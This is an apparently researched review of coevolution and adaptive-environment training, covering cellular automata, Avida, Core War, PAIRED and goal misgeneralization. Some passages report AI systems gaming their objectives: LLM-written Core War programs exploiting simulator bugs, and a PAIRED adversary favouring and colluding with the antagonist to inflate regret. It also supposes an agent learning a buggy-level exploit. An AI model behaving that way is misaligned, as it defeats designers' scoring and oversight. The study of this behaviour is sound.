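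Block expansion is the closest thing to an exploit in these experiments. It scores fairly well by detecting something that only correlates with the right answer, much like the scan model that recognised hospitals instead of pneumonia.

In both arms, 900 automata were placed on a grid, and each faced nine test patterns per generation for 5,000 generations, a total of 40.5 million evaluations per run. In the control arm, the computer generated new random tests every generation. In the coevolutionary arm, the tests evolved, and a test did well if the automaton at the same point on the grid got it wrong.

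| Version | Runs that found a particle strategy |
|---|---|
| Random tests | 2 of 100 |
| Evolving tests | 86 of 100 |
| Evolving tests that could not form particular patterns | 23 of 100 |

Pagie and Mitchell traced much of the difference to what they call deceptive blocks. While block-expanding automata dominated, the tests evolved long runs of 1s in patterns that were mostly 0s, and long runs of 0s in patterns that were mostly 1s, far more often than would occur by chance. Automata that relied on the shortcut got these patterns wrong. The third version in the table checks this explanation by letting each test evolve only its proportion of 1s. The computer generated a new random pattern with that proportion each time, so deceptive blocks could not be inherited, and the success rate fell from 86% to 23%.

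It was still well above the control's 2%, perhaps because the evolving tests started easy and became harder as the automata improved. A designer might have achieved some of that effect by hand. The control's tests included every proportion of 1s equally often, whereas the accuracy measure used patterns close to an even split, which are the hardest. Other studies of the same task, with different test distributions and both kinds of search, had mostly reported success rates between 0% and 40%, so 2% is at the low end for a control.

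Among runs that found a particle strategy, the best automaton was less accurate with fully evolving tests. It was right 76% of the time on average, compared with 80% when the tests could evolve only their proportion of 1s. Pagie and Mitchell suggest that the fully evolving tests had become so specialised in the weaknesses of current automata that they no longer resembled ordinary patterns, and that the automata then specialised in those tests. These averages compare 86 successful runs with 23, so some of the gap could come from which runs succeeded. But the explanation is plausible, and it means that with adaptive tests, automata can overfit to the evolving tests instead of to a fixed set.

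People also had to design the testers' reward carefully. Earlier coevolutionary versions of this task tended to cycle, with tests switching between mostly 0s and mostly 1s while the automata switched between the two default answers. Under Pagie and Mitchell's rule, a test scores zero if the automaton classifies it correctly, and otherwise scores the distance between its proportion of 1s and one half. This favours tests that ought to be easy but that the automaton gets wrong. Without a correction like this, the tests could drift towards nearly even splits, which almost any automaton struggles to classify.

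### Separating adaptation from sampling

Coevolution uses a small sample of tests, keeps the population varied, and directs the tests at current weaknesses. Williams (2004) tried to separate these effects on a simpler problem in *An Examination of Coevolutionary Learning*, a master's thesis that Mitchell supervised, by evolving mathematical formulas to match a target function at 676 points. A run succeeded if it produced a formula that was within 0.01 of the target at every point and survived for 50 generations. Each method got 50 runs of up to 500 generations.

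| Method | How it scored each formula | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Local coevolution | Nine evolving test points nearby on a grid | 78% |
| Global coevolution | All 2,500 evolving test points in the population | 52% |
| Random tests | Nine random points, redrawn every generation | 14% |
| Resource sharing | All 676 points, with extra credit for those few formulas matched | 12% |
| Complete testing | All 676 points, weighted equally | 0% |

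Random testing used the same number of points per formula as local coevolution, so a small, changing sample can't explain most of local coevolution's benefit. Diversity can't explain it either, because resource sharing kept the population diverse but seldom succeeded. Williams concluded that adaptive tests helped mainly by concentrating on weaknesses, and that they did this best when each test responded to its neighboring formula.

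Complete testing never found a correct formula, even though it evaluated each one on all 676 points per generation instead of nine. Formulas couldn't game this score by overfitting to a subset of the points. Similar formulas took over the population, and evolution then made only small improvements to them. Coevolution can therefore have a large advantage over a fixed objective even when that objective can't be gamed, so a higher success rate, such as Hillis also reported, may come entirely from better search.

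The size of the advantage also depends on details of the setup. Williams partly repeated a 1997 experiment by Pagie and Hogeweg, in which coevolution succeeded in 9 of 20 runs, only slightly more than the 7 for random tests, and complete testing succeeded in none. He found that coevolution did better when the test points started out scattered rather than in one place, which accounts for its higher success rate in his experiment. Neither he nor Pagie could explain why the success rate of random testing fell from 35% in the 1997 experiment to 14% in his.

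### Parasites in Avida

In the experiments described so far, somebody defined a task and the score measured it correctly. In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014) studied Avida, an artificial-life system with much less direction, in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for processing time. To get the resources it needed to reproduce, a host program had to perform at least one of nine logic functions. A function's complexity is the smallest number of NAND operations (a basic logical building block) needed to compute it, from one to five. More complex functions earned no extra resources.

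Parasites are also self-copying programs. A parasite can infect a host only if it performs a function that the host also performs, and it then takes 80% of the host's processing time. A host can therefore escape by switching to a function that the parasites around it don't perform.

Zaman and colleagues ran 50 populations with parasites and 50 without. The hardest function, EQUALS, evolved in 17 of the populations with parasites and in none of the others. In an earlier Avida experiment that had no parasites but gave more processing time for harder functions, EQUALS evolved in 23 of 50 populations. A fixed reward scheme designed for the purpose therefore did at least as well as parasites, though the comparison is rough because the two setups also differ in other ways. With parasites, however, the populations progressed without anyone having to work out the intermediate rewards.

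The researchers also tested hosts against parasites that could not evolve in response to them. In one version, they froze the mix of parasite types from halfway through an earlier run, so the hosts faced varied but unchanging opponents. In another, they replayed the recorded changes in a parasite population, so the opponents kept changing but did not respond to the current hosts. Hosts in both versions evolved more complex functions than hosts without parasites, but less complex ones than hosts whose parasites could respond.

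The replay comes close to separating the effect of opponents that adapt from the effect of opponents that only change, which Hillis could not do. However, hosts drove the replayed parasites extinct in 30 populations, compared with 12 when the parasites could adapt, and extinct parasites exert no pressure. The frozen parasites died out in only 3 of 49 populations, and complexity still fell short of the level in full coevolution. So the parasites' inability to respond does seem to matter, and extinction alone can't explain the lower complexity.

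Old parasites also mattered. Individual parasites often performed four or five functions, including ones that hosts had abandoned, so a host could not escape for long by returning to an earlier function. Zaman and colleagues tested this with a simplified version in which a single resistant host mutant faced a single parasite mutant, then the reverse, for 50 rounds. This removed most of the advantage of keeping old abilities. Host complexity ended up no higher than without parasites, so in terms of the exposure argument, old tests had to stay in use for complexity to increase.

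The parasites favored hosts that could escape infection, whether or not those hosts were complex. When the researchers started populations with hosts that already performed EQUALS, adding parasites made complexity drop quickly, because hosts could escape infection by switching to simpler functions. Complexity levelled off once those escapes ran out, at about the same level as in populations that started with simple hosts. A designer who wanted EQUALS would have lost much of it in the early generations, even though the same process had produced it in 17 populations that started without it.

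### Digital Red Queen

In *Digital Red Queen*, which Sakana AI published with MIT collaborators in January 2026, a language model writes the competing programs. The programs, called warriors, compete in Core War, a 1984 game in which they share one block of memory in a simulated computer and take turns executing instructions. A warrior can eliminate a rival by writing an invalid instruction where the rival is about to execute. The memory doesn't separate code from data, so warriors can also copy or rewrite themselves and overwrite one another. Human players have developed strategies for the game over several decades, which gives researchers many opponents to use in a held-out test.

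The algorithm starts with one warrior. In the first round, it evolves a second warrior to beat the first. In the next, it evolves a third to do well against both, and so on. Earlier warriors never change, so the opponents are fixed within each round and change only between rounds. A parameter $K$ limits how many of the most recent warriors a new one faces. With $K = 1$, it faces only the latest champion, and with $K = 10$ it faces up to ten. Sakana AI presents the algorithm as a deliberately minimal version of earlier self-play methods, not as a new technique.

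Within a round, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini writes and revises warriors in the game's assembly language. The search sorts them into a grid by how many parallel threads they start and how much memory they touch, and it keeps the best warrior in each cell, which stops one kind of program from crowding out all the others. When the researchers replaced the grid with a single cell, performance fell, especially in later rounds. Each round's search also starts with all the earlier champions.

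The fitness formula rewards surviving and outlasting others. In a battle among $N$ warriors over $T$ time steps, let $A^i_\tau$ be 1 if warrior $i$ is still alive at step $\tau$ and 0 if it isn't. Its fitness is

$$F_i = \sum_{\tau=1}^{T} \frac{N}{T} \cdot \frac{A^i_\tau}{\sum_j A^j_\tau}.$$

At each step, the surviving warriors share $N/T$ points equally. In a battle between two warriors, each scores 1 if both survive to the end. If one kills the other halfway through, the winner scores 1.5 (half a point before the kill and one point after it) and the loser scores 0.5. An early kill therefore earns more points than a late one. The researchers ran each battle for up to 80,000 steps and averaged 20 battles from random starting positions.

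They first tried the method with fixed opponents. For each of 294 warriors written by people, they ran a single round of 1,000 iterations to evolve a warrior against that one opponent. Of the human warriors, 89.1% lost to at least one evolved warrior, and 96.3% lost to or tied with at least one. But on average, a single evolved warrior beat or tied only 27.9% of the human warriors, so most of the evolved warriors were specialists.

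The second experiment used changing opponents in 96 runs, each started from a different human warrior. The researchers measured the generality of each round's champion as the share of 317 human warriors it could beat or tie. Average generality rose over the rounds for every history length. Sakana AI points out that this happened without optimising against the large set of human warriors used as the test. One of the strongest evolved warriors beat 80.1% of the human warriors and beat or tied 84.5%.

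Counting ties makes the measure somewhat generous, since a program that survived every battle without winning any would score 100%. This warrior did more than survive, because ties added only about four percentage points to its score.

A longer history also reduced cycling. The researchers counted groups of three champions in which the first beat the second, the second beat the third and the third beat the first. The number of these cycles fell by 77% as $K$ rose from 1 to 10. A warrior that must beat ten predecessors has less to gain from a strategy that beats the latest one and loses to the others. As in Avida, keeping old opponents limited how much each side could gain by returning to earlier strategies.

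Runs that started from different human warriors also drifted towards similar behaviour, measured by a warrior's results against each human opponent, although their code stayed just as varied. The convergence was weak and visible only across many runs, and at the observed rate full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. It suggests that the warriors were finding strategies that work well in Core War generally, instead of tricks specific to their own opponents. However, separate runs could also converge by finding the same bug in the simulator, so the convergence is not evidence against gaming.

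The difference between the 27.9% in the first experiment and the higher generality of later champions may not be due only to changing opponents, because later champions had several rounds of search and specialists had only one. A proper control would keep evolving warriors against the same single opponent for as many rounds. A better one would also include a fixed pool of varied opponents, because facing ten rivals at once could improve generality even if none of them changed. Generality rose even with $K = 1$, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from changing opponents and how much from accumulated search. The fall in cycles is easier to interpret because it comes from comparing different history lengths within the same algorithm.

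### Known and unknown opponents in capture the flag

*Beyond Static Evaluation* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) includes a comparison with fixed opponents, which the Core War experiment lacked. The researchers used language models to evolve programs for a capture-the-flag competition between teams of three simulated boats. Their system, FAMOU, adds each new champion to the pool of opponents and gives more weight to the opponent the current champion does worst against. Two existing systems, ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, kept their opponents fixed. All three systems started from the same four hand-written programs and ran for 400 iterations, with three runs each. The researchers then tested the resulting programs against five opponents from training and five not used in training.

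| System | Opponents during training | Win rate, known opponents | Win rate, unseen opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAMOU | Growing pool | 74.3% | 61.7% |
| ShinkaEvolve | Fixed | 78.0% | 34.2% |
| OpenEvolve | Fixed | 68.8% | 31.2% |

These figures are for programs written by DeepSeek-V4-Flash. ShinkaEvolve did slightly better than FAMOU against the opponents it had trained on and far worse against unseen ones, which is consistent with overfitting. When Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the programs, FAMOU again did best against unseen opponents, at 53.0% compared with 33.5% and 26.2%.

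It is less certain how much of this was due to coevolution. FAMOU got the same number of iterations as the others but more computation, because it also replayed promising programs over 20 games per opponent. The extra games probably helped a good deal. In preliminary experiments, scores from three games were almost unrelated to scores from longer evaluations (rank correlation 0.11), so a system that relied on three games would often have kept the wrong program. When Li and colleagues removed one component at a time, removing the longer evaluations caused the largest drop in a combined measure of wins and scoring margin, from 0.521 to 0.385. Removing the growing pool lowered it to 0.450, which was not a statistically significant drop ($p = 0.084$). Each variant ran only once, and Li and colleagues call the results suggestive.

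The size of FAMOU's lead also depends on the measure used. The competition ranked teams by total captures, so a 5–0 win counted for much more than a 1–0 win. The average score difference per game reflects this ranking better than the win rate does. By that measure, FAMOU led ShinkaEvolve with DeepSeek only slightly, 0.83 to 0.73, a gap well within the variation between FAMOU's own runs. FAMOU's program did later finish first in the competition's hardware round-robin and third in simulation.

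### Errors that opponents do not correct

These experiments mostly examine the effects of gaps in the tests, because the scoring itself was sound. A sorting network earned credit for sorting correctly, and a cellular automaton for giving the right answer. Even the block-expanding automata, the closest case to gaming, lost points as soon as a test exposed their shortcut. These conditions favour the exposure argument, and adaptive tests did well under them.

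In Core War, too, only the opponents changed. The fitness formula and the simulator that decided which warriors were alive stayed the same in every round. If a bug had made the simulator count a dead warrior as alive, warriors could therefore have kept earning points from it as the opponents changed.

Some of the language model's programs exploited edge cases in the simulator's code, including exponential growth that produced extremely large integers. These exploits may have raised the warriors' fitness or only disrupted the simulation. In either case, the researchers handled them by writing extra code around the simulator, because the evolving opponents did not.

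## Experiments with training environments that adapt to the agent

Training can also adapt an agent's environment. A program might move the walls of a maze, or widen the gaps in an obstacle course once the agent can cross them. Researchers call this unsupervised environment design. In the main experiments, people wrote the reward and never changed it, so the experiments test whether an adapting environment helps an agent learn the rewarded behavior. There is much less evidence on whether it also stops an agent from gaming a faulty reward.

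### Obstacle courses that grow with the walker

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) trained simulated two-legged walkers on courses that their algorithm, Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET), generated during the run. A walker earned reward for moving forward, lost a little for tilting its body or using its motors, and lost 100 points if it fell. A course counted as solved when the walker reached the end with a score of at least 230.

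A run starts with one flat course and one untrained walker. The algorithm makes new courses by randomly altering existing ones whose walkers score at least 200. It keeps a new course only if a current walker scores between 50 and 300 on it, which excludes courses that are too hard or too easy, and it gives priority to the most novel ones. Each walker trains on its own course. From time to time the algorithm also tries walkers on one another's courses, and if one scores higher than the course's own walker, it replaces that walker.

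Wang and colleagues compared POET with a fixed objective by training new walkers from scratch, with the same optimiser, on courses that POET had solved. On three courses with wide gaps, rough ground and high stumps, the best scores from five runs were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. These walkers moved forward until they met a serious obstacle and then froze, which avoided the penalty for falling. One lowered a foot to the bottom of a gap and balanced there until time ran out.

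Freezing earned far less reward than crossing the gap, so it wasn't specification gaming, though it looks similar. The search had got stuck, and POET helped it get unstuck, much as evolving tests did for Williams's formulas.

Another of POET's walkers comes closer to gaming. On flat ground it learned to shuffle along in a kneeling position, which was enough to pass the threshold score of 230. POET then created a version of the course with small stumps, where the walker had to stand and jump. POET copied the standing walker back to the flat course, where it eventually scored 349, while the kneeling walker reached only 309 with the same amount of further training. POET kept the standing walker only because it scored higher on flat ground, and would have kept the kneeling one if that had scored higher, even if the designer wanted upright walking.

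Wang and colleagues also tried a fixed curriculum that moved in steps from flat ground to a target course. It often reached the easiest class of target but not the harder ones. The comparison favours POET because the targets were all courses it had already solved, and because the curriculum's budget matched only the training steps along each target's line of ancestors. POET kept up to 20 courses active at once, and the budget excluded the steps it spent on courses outside that line. Some of that extra training probably helped, because POET solved none of the hardest class of courses when the researchers turned off transfers between courses.

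### Three players and an estimate of regret

POET relies on hand-picked score limits to keep its courses at a useful difficulty. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, instead used regret, the gap between the best achievable score and the agent's score. Placing walls at random rarely produces an interesting maze, and a maze-builder rewarded for the agent's low scores tends to wall off the goal. Rewarding the maze-builder for regret removes the incentive to block the goal, because no agent can do well in an impossible maze and the regret is therefore zero.

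The best achievable score is usually unknown, so their method, PAIRED, estimates it with a second agent. The protagonist is the agent that the designer wants to train. The antagonist attempts the same environments, and an adversary builds them. Both agents make several attempts at each environment $\theta$, and the estimated regret is

$$\max_{\tau^A} U^{\theta}(\tau^A) - \mathbb{E}_{\tau^P}\left[U^{\theta}(\tau^P)\right],$$

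which is the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average score. The adversary's reward is this gap. In the basic algorithm, the antagonist also gains from a wide gap and the protagonist from a narrow one. If finishing quickly earns more, the gap is widest on the easiest tasks that the protagonist still fails, so the tasks start easy and become harder as it learns.

The aim is a minimax regret policy, one whose worst regret in any environment is as small as possible. Dennis and colleagues give an example with five environments. A cautious policy scores 75 in all of them. Five rival policies each score 100 in four environments and 0 in the fifth, which is different for each rival. The rivals have a higher average score, 80 against 75, but their worst regret is 100, compared with 25 for the cautious policy. Training on the average would therefore pick a policy that scores 0 in one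 environment, whereas minimax regret picks the cautious one. Dennis and colleagues prove that PAIRED's protagonist has a minimax regret policy if the three players reach an equilibrium in which the adversary and antagonist cannot jointly do better against it.

In Labyrinth, a hand-designed maze that the agents had not seen in training, PAIRED's agents reached the goal in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents trained against a score-minimising adversary and 0% for agents trained on random levels. In a harder maze, also hand-designed and unseen, the figures were 18%, 0% and 0%. This is good evidence that PAIRED helps agents generalise when they are rewarded for reaching the intended goal.

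### An environment-maker that took sides

The adversary in PAIRED could also game its own objective. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 first-hand anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, describes an attempt by Dennis and colleagues to use PAIRED in a robotics task. The adversary could change the resistance of a simulated robot's joints as it moved. It appeared to tell the two agents apart, applying noticeably stronger forces to the protagonist and making the task easier for the antagonist. This widened the score gap, and training did not work.

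The researchers never fully established how the adversary did this. The two agents may have moved differently enough for the adversary to tell from the robot's current state which was in control. The antagonist might even have learned to return to states that the adversary could recognise.

The score gap estimates regret only if both agents face the same environment. Suppose the antagonist scores 90 with forces that help it and the protagonist scores 20 with forces that hold it back, so the estimated regret is 70. If nobody could score more than 20 under the protagonist's forces, its true regret is zero and it has nothing to learn. The adversary thus earned its reward without making the useful training environments the designers wanted. The adversary and antagonist also colluded. The equilibrium theorem requires them to coordinate, but their shared reward encouraged a kind of coordination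 the designers had not intended.

In the robotics experiment that Dennis and colleagues published, which used a simulated one-legged hopper, the adversary could see only the time step and both agents received the same forces, so the adversary could not favour one of them. As in Davis's cellular automata, people provided the protection by limiting what a learner could do.

### Finding the rare levels that matter

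The most relevant experiments concern goal misgeneralization, where the reward is right but the agent learns a different goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a mouse rewarded for reaching cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner, so a mouse that learns to go to that corner does almost as well as one that learns to find cheese.

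They call a level distinguishing if an agent could pursue the proxy goal (the corner) perfectly and still score more than $C$ below the best possible score on the true goal (the cheese), where scores range from 0 to 1. Let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing levels in training and $\beta$ their share after deployment. Real training doesn't find the perfect policy, so they assume it may stop at any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best.

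Their first theorem covers training on a fixed distribution of levels. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, training would accept some policy that pursues the proxy perfectly and falls more than $\beta C$ short after deployment. Training would accept this policy because it loses nothing on ordinary levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$, which is within the tolerance.

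The second theorem covers training against an adversary that picks whichever distribution of levels gives the current policy the most regret. Let $G(\pi, \Lambda)$ be the expected regret of policy $\pi$ on distribution $\Lambda$. Any policy that comes within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible worst-case regret satisfies

$$G(\pi, \Lambda_{\text{deploy}}) \le \max_{\Lambda} G(\pi, \Lambda) \le \varepsilon.$$

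The first inequality holds because the adversary could have picked the deployment levels. The second holds because the agent can see the whole level, so a single policy can be optimal in every level, which makes the lowest possible worst-case regret zero.

For example, suppose that 1% of training levels are distinguishing, with the cheese away from the corner, and that the optimiser tolerates an average shortfall of 0.02. A mouse that always goes to the corner gets the best possible score on the other 99% of levels. Even if it scores 0 instead of 1 on the distinguishing levels, its average shortfall is 0.01, so it passes. An adversary that chooses the levels will pick only distinguishing ones. The mouse's regret there is 1, fifty times the tolerance, so it fails. As in the exposure argument, the fault is caught because a larger share of the tests reveal it.

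Neither theorem predicts the outcome of a particular training run. The first shows only that misgeneralization is possible. A mouse that seeks cheese would also pass, and the theorem does not determine whether training will produce that mouse or the one that misgeneralizes. The second assumes a perfect adversary. If the adversary always comes within $\eta$ of the maximum regret, the guarantee weakens from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon + \eta$. The adversary also has to select levels for regret, not just difficulty. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that an adversary rewarded when the mouse scores low can pick levels where the cheese is unreachable, which teach the mouse nothing. In their experiments, agents trained this way did not become capable in any levels.

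### Three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these predictions in three small maze worlds. In Keys and Chests, the mouse gets a reward for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Collecting every key helps when keys are scarce but wastes time when they are plentiful.

| World | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels | Distinguishing share at which fixed sampling worked |
|---|---|---|---|
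| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese elsewhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

The experiments varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from one in 100,000 to one in ten, with 0% and 100% as baselines, and then tested each agent on 256 distinguishing levels. The control was domain randomization, which samples new levels from the same distribution throughout training. The two adaptive methods were robust prioritized level replay, which stores high-regret levels and trains the agent on them, and ACCEL, which also edits stored levels to make similar ones. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

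Each adaptive method ran with two measures of regret. One used an algorithm that computed the exact best possible score for each level. The other, which requires no special knowledge of the task, used the highest score the agent had achieved on that level.

Agents trained with fixed sampling misgeneralized when the share of distinguishing levels fell below the values in the table. They did well on ordinary levels and competently pursued the proxy on distinguishing ones, so they had not simply failed to learn. In Cheese in the Corner, every adaptive method avoided misgeneralization when only 1% of levels were distinguishing. ACCEL with exact regret avoided it in all three worlds at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000. In nearly all cases, the adaptive methods trained agents on distinguishing levels much more often than those levels occurred in the original distribution.

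This comparison is fairly strong because both arms had the same reward, number of steps for updating the agent and held-out test. The adaptive methods used more computation because they also ran the agent on levels to score them, and training took roughly twice as long. However, training the fixed-sampling agents for much longer in Cheese on a Dish made them only slightly more robust, so extra computation probably doesn't explain the gap in that world.

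When training contained no distinguishing levels, the adaptive methods also misgeneralized because they had none to find. A version of ACCEL whose edits could create such levels avoided this, even when training started with none. In Cheese in the Corner, for example, its edits could move the cheese. An adaptive method can therefore reveal a wrong goal only if its generator can produce distinguishing levels. The researchers could easily ensure this in these worlds because they already knew the proxy.

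The main failure was in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL did worse than fixed sampling when it estimated regret from past scores. An agent that over-collects keys rarely gets a high score on a distinguishing level by chance, so the estimate of the best possible score is too low. Suppose the best possible score is 3, but the agent has never scored more than 1.5 and currently averages 1.4. Its true regret is 1.6, but the estimate is 0.1, so the level looks hardly worth training on. Abdel Sadek and colleagues think ACCEL's level editing made this worse by giving the adversary more freedom to follow a bad estimate.

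### Poor estimates and stalled learning

The same weakness appeared in a simulated robot-navigation task. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested the two most common regret estimates on 2,500 levels, spread evenly from levels the agent never solved to levels it always solved. Neither estimate reliably picked out the levels the agent solved only some of the time. One rose slightly with the agent's success rate, and the other was so noisy that it gave high priority to many levels the agent had already mastered. Rutherford and colleagues suspect the agent was bad at predicting its own score, which both estimates rely on. Exact regret worked well in the settings where they could compute it.

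They proposed choosing levels by learnability instead. If the agent solves a level with probability $p$, its learnability is

$$p(1 - p),$$

which is zero for levels that the agent always or never solves and highest when it solves half. This simple rule outperformed the existing methods in four test domains.

Selecting levels by learnability may be a poor way to find a wrong goal, though. A mouse that always goes to the corner never reaches cheese placed elsewhere, so its success rate $p$ is zero on the levels that would expose its wrong goal, and this method would never select them. Selecting by regret would put those levels first. Real agents explore a little, so $p$ would seldom be exactly zero, but the levels would still rank low on learnability. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had studied learnability in the context of goal misgeneralization.

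Other ways of estimating regret have their own drawbacks. PAIRED depends on its antagonist, and *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (2021) notes that if the antagonist stops improving, the adversary can't keep training the protagonist. Another method trains a separate agent to solve each level. According to *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this takes so much computation that better estimates mean examining fewer levels. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes misestimated regret as a fundamental challenge, partly because an environment generator can focus on tasks where the agent does badly through randomness. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) continues the work on better estimates.

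Learning can stall even when regret is computed exactly. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) describes an agent that trains on two kinds of level. In a T-shaped maze, the goal is at the end of one arm, but the agent can't see which. It scores 1 for choosing correctly and -1 for choosing wrongly, so guessing averages 0, while an agent that knew the answer would score 1. The regret is therefore 1, and training can't reduce it. The other levels are ordinary mazes where the maximum reward is 0.9, so regret can't exceed 0.9. An adversary that maximises regret will keep choosing T-mazes, and the agent may never learn to solve the ordinary ones.

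This also limits the guarantee against goal misgeneralization. When agents can't see the whole level, Abdel Sadek and colleagues must loosen their bound by the difference between the lowest achievable worst-case regret and the lowest achievable regret on the deployment levels. For an agent deployed in Beukman and colleagues' ordinary mazes, that difference is $1.0 - 0 = 1.0$. The maximum reward in those mazes is only 0.9, so a bound loosened by 1.0 guarantees nothing.

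Beukman and colleagues solve the problem in stages. Once the adversary has settled on the T-mazes, their method fixes the agent's behaviour in the situations they contain, starts a new contest over the remaining levels, and repeats the process. In tests where much of the regret was unavoidable, agents trained this way kept learning after standard regret-based training had stalled.

### When the reward is wrong in the rare levels

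Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward reliably favours the true goal in distinguishing levels, which is their most important assumption for specification gaming. They acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in such corner cases. In their experiments, agents always received reward for cheese or opened chests. The agents learned the wrong goal from a correct specification, so the results are evidence about goal misgeneralization, not about gaming a flawed reward.

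Any error in the reward carries over to regret, as with the CoastRunners lagoon, and the second theorem holds for whatever reward the designer supplies. If a designer wants the mouse to find cheese but mistakenly rewards it for reaching the corner, the theorem guarantees that the mouse will go to the corner almost wherever it can. Training on a fixed distribution in which the cheese is seldom outside the corner might, by luck, have produced a mouse that seeks cheese instead.

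A reward that is wrong only in rare levels could be worse still. Suppose an agent playing as intended earns at most 1 in any level, but a simulator bug in one level in 1,000 lets an agent earn 5. Under fixed sampling, the exploit adds only 0.004 to the average score, so the agent may never learn it. But an agent playing as intended has a regret of 4 in the buggy level, higher than in any other level. An adversary that could calculate regret exactly would keep choosing that level until the agent learned the exploit. An adversary that estimated regret from past scores would do the same once the agent had triggered the bug by accident. None of these experiments included a reward with this kind of fault, so the prediction is untested.

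The same search could help a designer who inspects the levels the adversary selects, since the buggy level would be near the top of the list. Dennis and colleagues similarly hope that generated environments will reveal troublesome cases before deployment. Someone would still have to recognise the high score as a fault and correct the reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods could treat the true goal as uncertain in rare levels and encourage safe behaviour there, instead of training the agent to maximise a reward that may be wrong.

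## Measured failures of coevolution and self-play

Researchers have measured several ways in which agents can keep winning, or keep drawing level, without getting much better at the game. This happens even though contests are among the easier things to score correctly, since a predator either catches its prey or doesn't, and a Go program wins or loses under published rules. Most of these failures are stalled learning or overfitting, but one can be specification gaming.

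### Strategies that go round in circles

*How Co-Evolution can Enhance the Adaptive Power of Artificial Evolution* (Nolfi and Floreano, 1998) described a loop of four strategies among simulated predator and prey robots. Predators could chase prey or wait for them to come close, and prey could hide near a wall or keep running.

| | Prey hides | Prey runs |
|---|---|---|
| **Predator chases** | Predator wins | Prey wins |
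| **Predator waits** | Prey wins | Predator wins |

Chasing works on hidden prey, which can sense a predator only when it is within a few centimetres, but fails on running prey, which are twice as fast as predators. Waiting catches running prey that come too close, but not hidden prey, because the predator never approaches them.

Suppose all the predators chase and all the prey hide. Running then spreads among the prey, and waiting spreads among the predators in response. The prey go back to hiding, and the predators go back to chasing. Each switch turns a loss into a win, but neither side has improved, because every strategy still beats exactly one of the two opposing strategies. Real contests are less predictable than this table because each strategy is a family of similar behaviours that win with some probability.

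Nolfi and Floreano evolved 100 predators and 100 prey for 100 generations in each of ten runs. A predator scored 1 if it touched the prey within the time limit, and otherwise the prey scored 1. In the best run, running spread among the prey at generation 21, disappeared 15 generations later, and came back at generations 58 and 98. On average across the runs, later robots did no better than earlier ones against the full set of opponents.

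Some prey circled while they waited, then sped away when they sensed a predator. This compromise could work against both kinds of predator, but it didn't last, possibly because it was slightly worse against each kind than the specialised response. In an invented example, prey using the compromise escape either kind of predator 80% of the time, while prey that always run escape chasers 90% of the time and waiters 10% of the time. Running averages only 50% if the two kinds of predator are equally common, but it does better than the compromise when nearly all the predators are chasers.

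This kind of cycling is stalled learning. The winning predators caught the prey they faced, and none exploited an error in the score.

One of the two treatments Nolfi and Floreano tried was a "hall of fame", an idea from Rosin and Belew, which keeps the best individual of every generation as a future opponent. The original runs had tested each robot against the champions of the previous ten generations. When they instead drew ten opponents at random from all previous generations, both sides improved fairly steadily, and their final champions beat most earlier opponents. This is consistent with Digital Red Queen, where longer histories also reduced cycling.

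The drawback is that more and more of the opponents come from old generations. After 100 generations, a random draw of ten includes on average only one from the latest ten generations. Cartlidge (2004) argues in *Rules of Engagement* that the process eventually turns into ordinary evolution against a fixed test and can get stuck in the same way.

In the other treatment, Nolfi and Floreano gave the prey a wide-angle camera and went back to using opponents from the previous ten generations instead of the full archive. Prey that could see predators coming could refine their escapes instead of switching strategy. Performance rose on both sides, although the predators in the best run declined over the last 20 generations. Whether strategies cycle therefore depends partly on what the agents can sense, which a designer may not consider part of the scoring.

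*Governing Strategic Dynamics* (Shi, Xie and Li, 2025) adds a stable reference to the fitness score by combining each individual's result against one long-lasting "marker" opponent with its average result against current opponents. The marker changes only when certain conditions are met. In rock-paper-scissors, adding the marker reduced the KL divergence, a statistical distance, between an evolutionary method's final strategy and the equilibrium by a factor of more than 100. In a version with 1,000 possible moves, it reduced the distance by only about 5%, and a rival method that builds up a pool of strategies came much closer to the equilibrium. A stable reference seems to help, but much less in the large games where designers most need it.

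A coevolutionary algorithm can find an equilibrium and then lose it. Benford and Lehre have developed a way to prove when such an algorithm will reliably keep an equilibrium it has found.

### Measuring progress against other generations

A steady win rate can hide cycling, so in 1995 Cliff and Miller proposed testing the best individual of each generation against the best opponents of all earlier generations. They plotted the results as a shaded grid, where steady progress appears as a smooth gradient, cycling as diagonal bands, and no change as a uniform shade. Cartlidge found that real plots can be ambiguous and recommended using them alongside other measures.

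Nolfi and Floreano extended the test to opponents from later generations. Their version could show, for instance, that a predator from generation 90 was no better than one from generation 30 against prey from generation 50.

Testing an agent against its ancestors is still limited because they come from the same run, and an agent that beats all of them can lose to an unfamiliar opponent. Researchers therefore distinguish historical progress (improvement against past opponents) from global progress (improvement against all possible opponents). Simione and Nolfi (2019) reported that no earlier competitive coevolution experiment had shown long-term global progress; the populations usually cycled through strategies instead.

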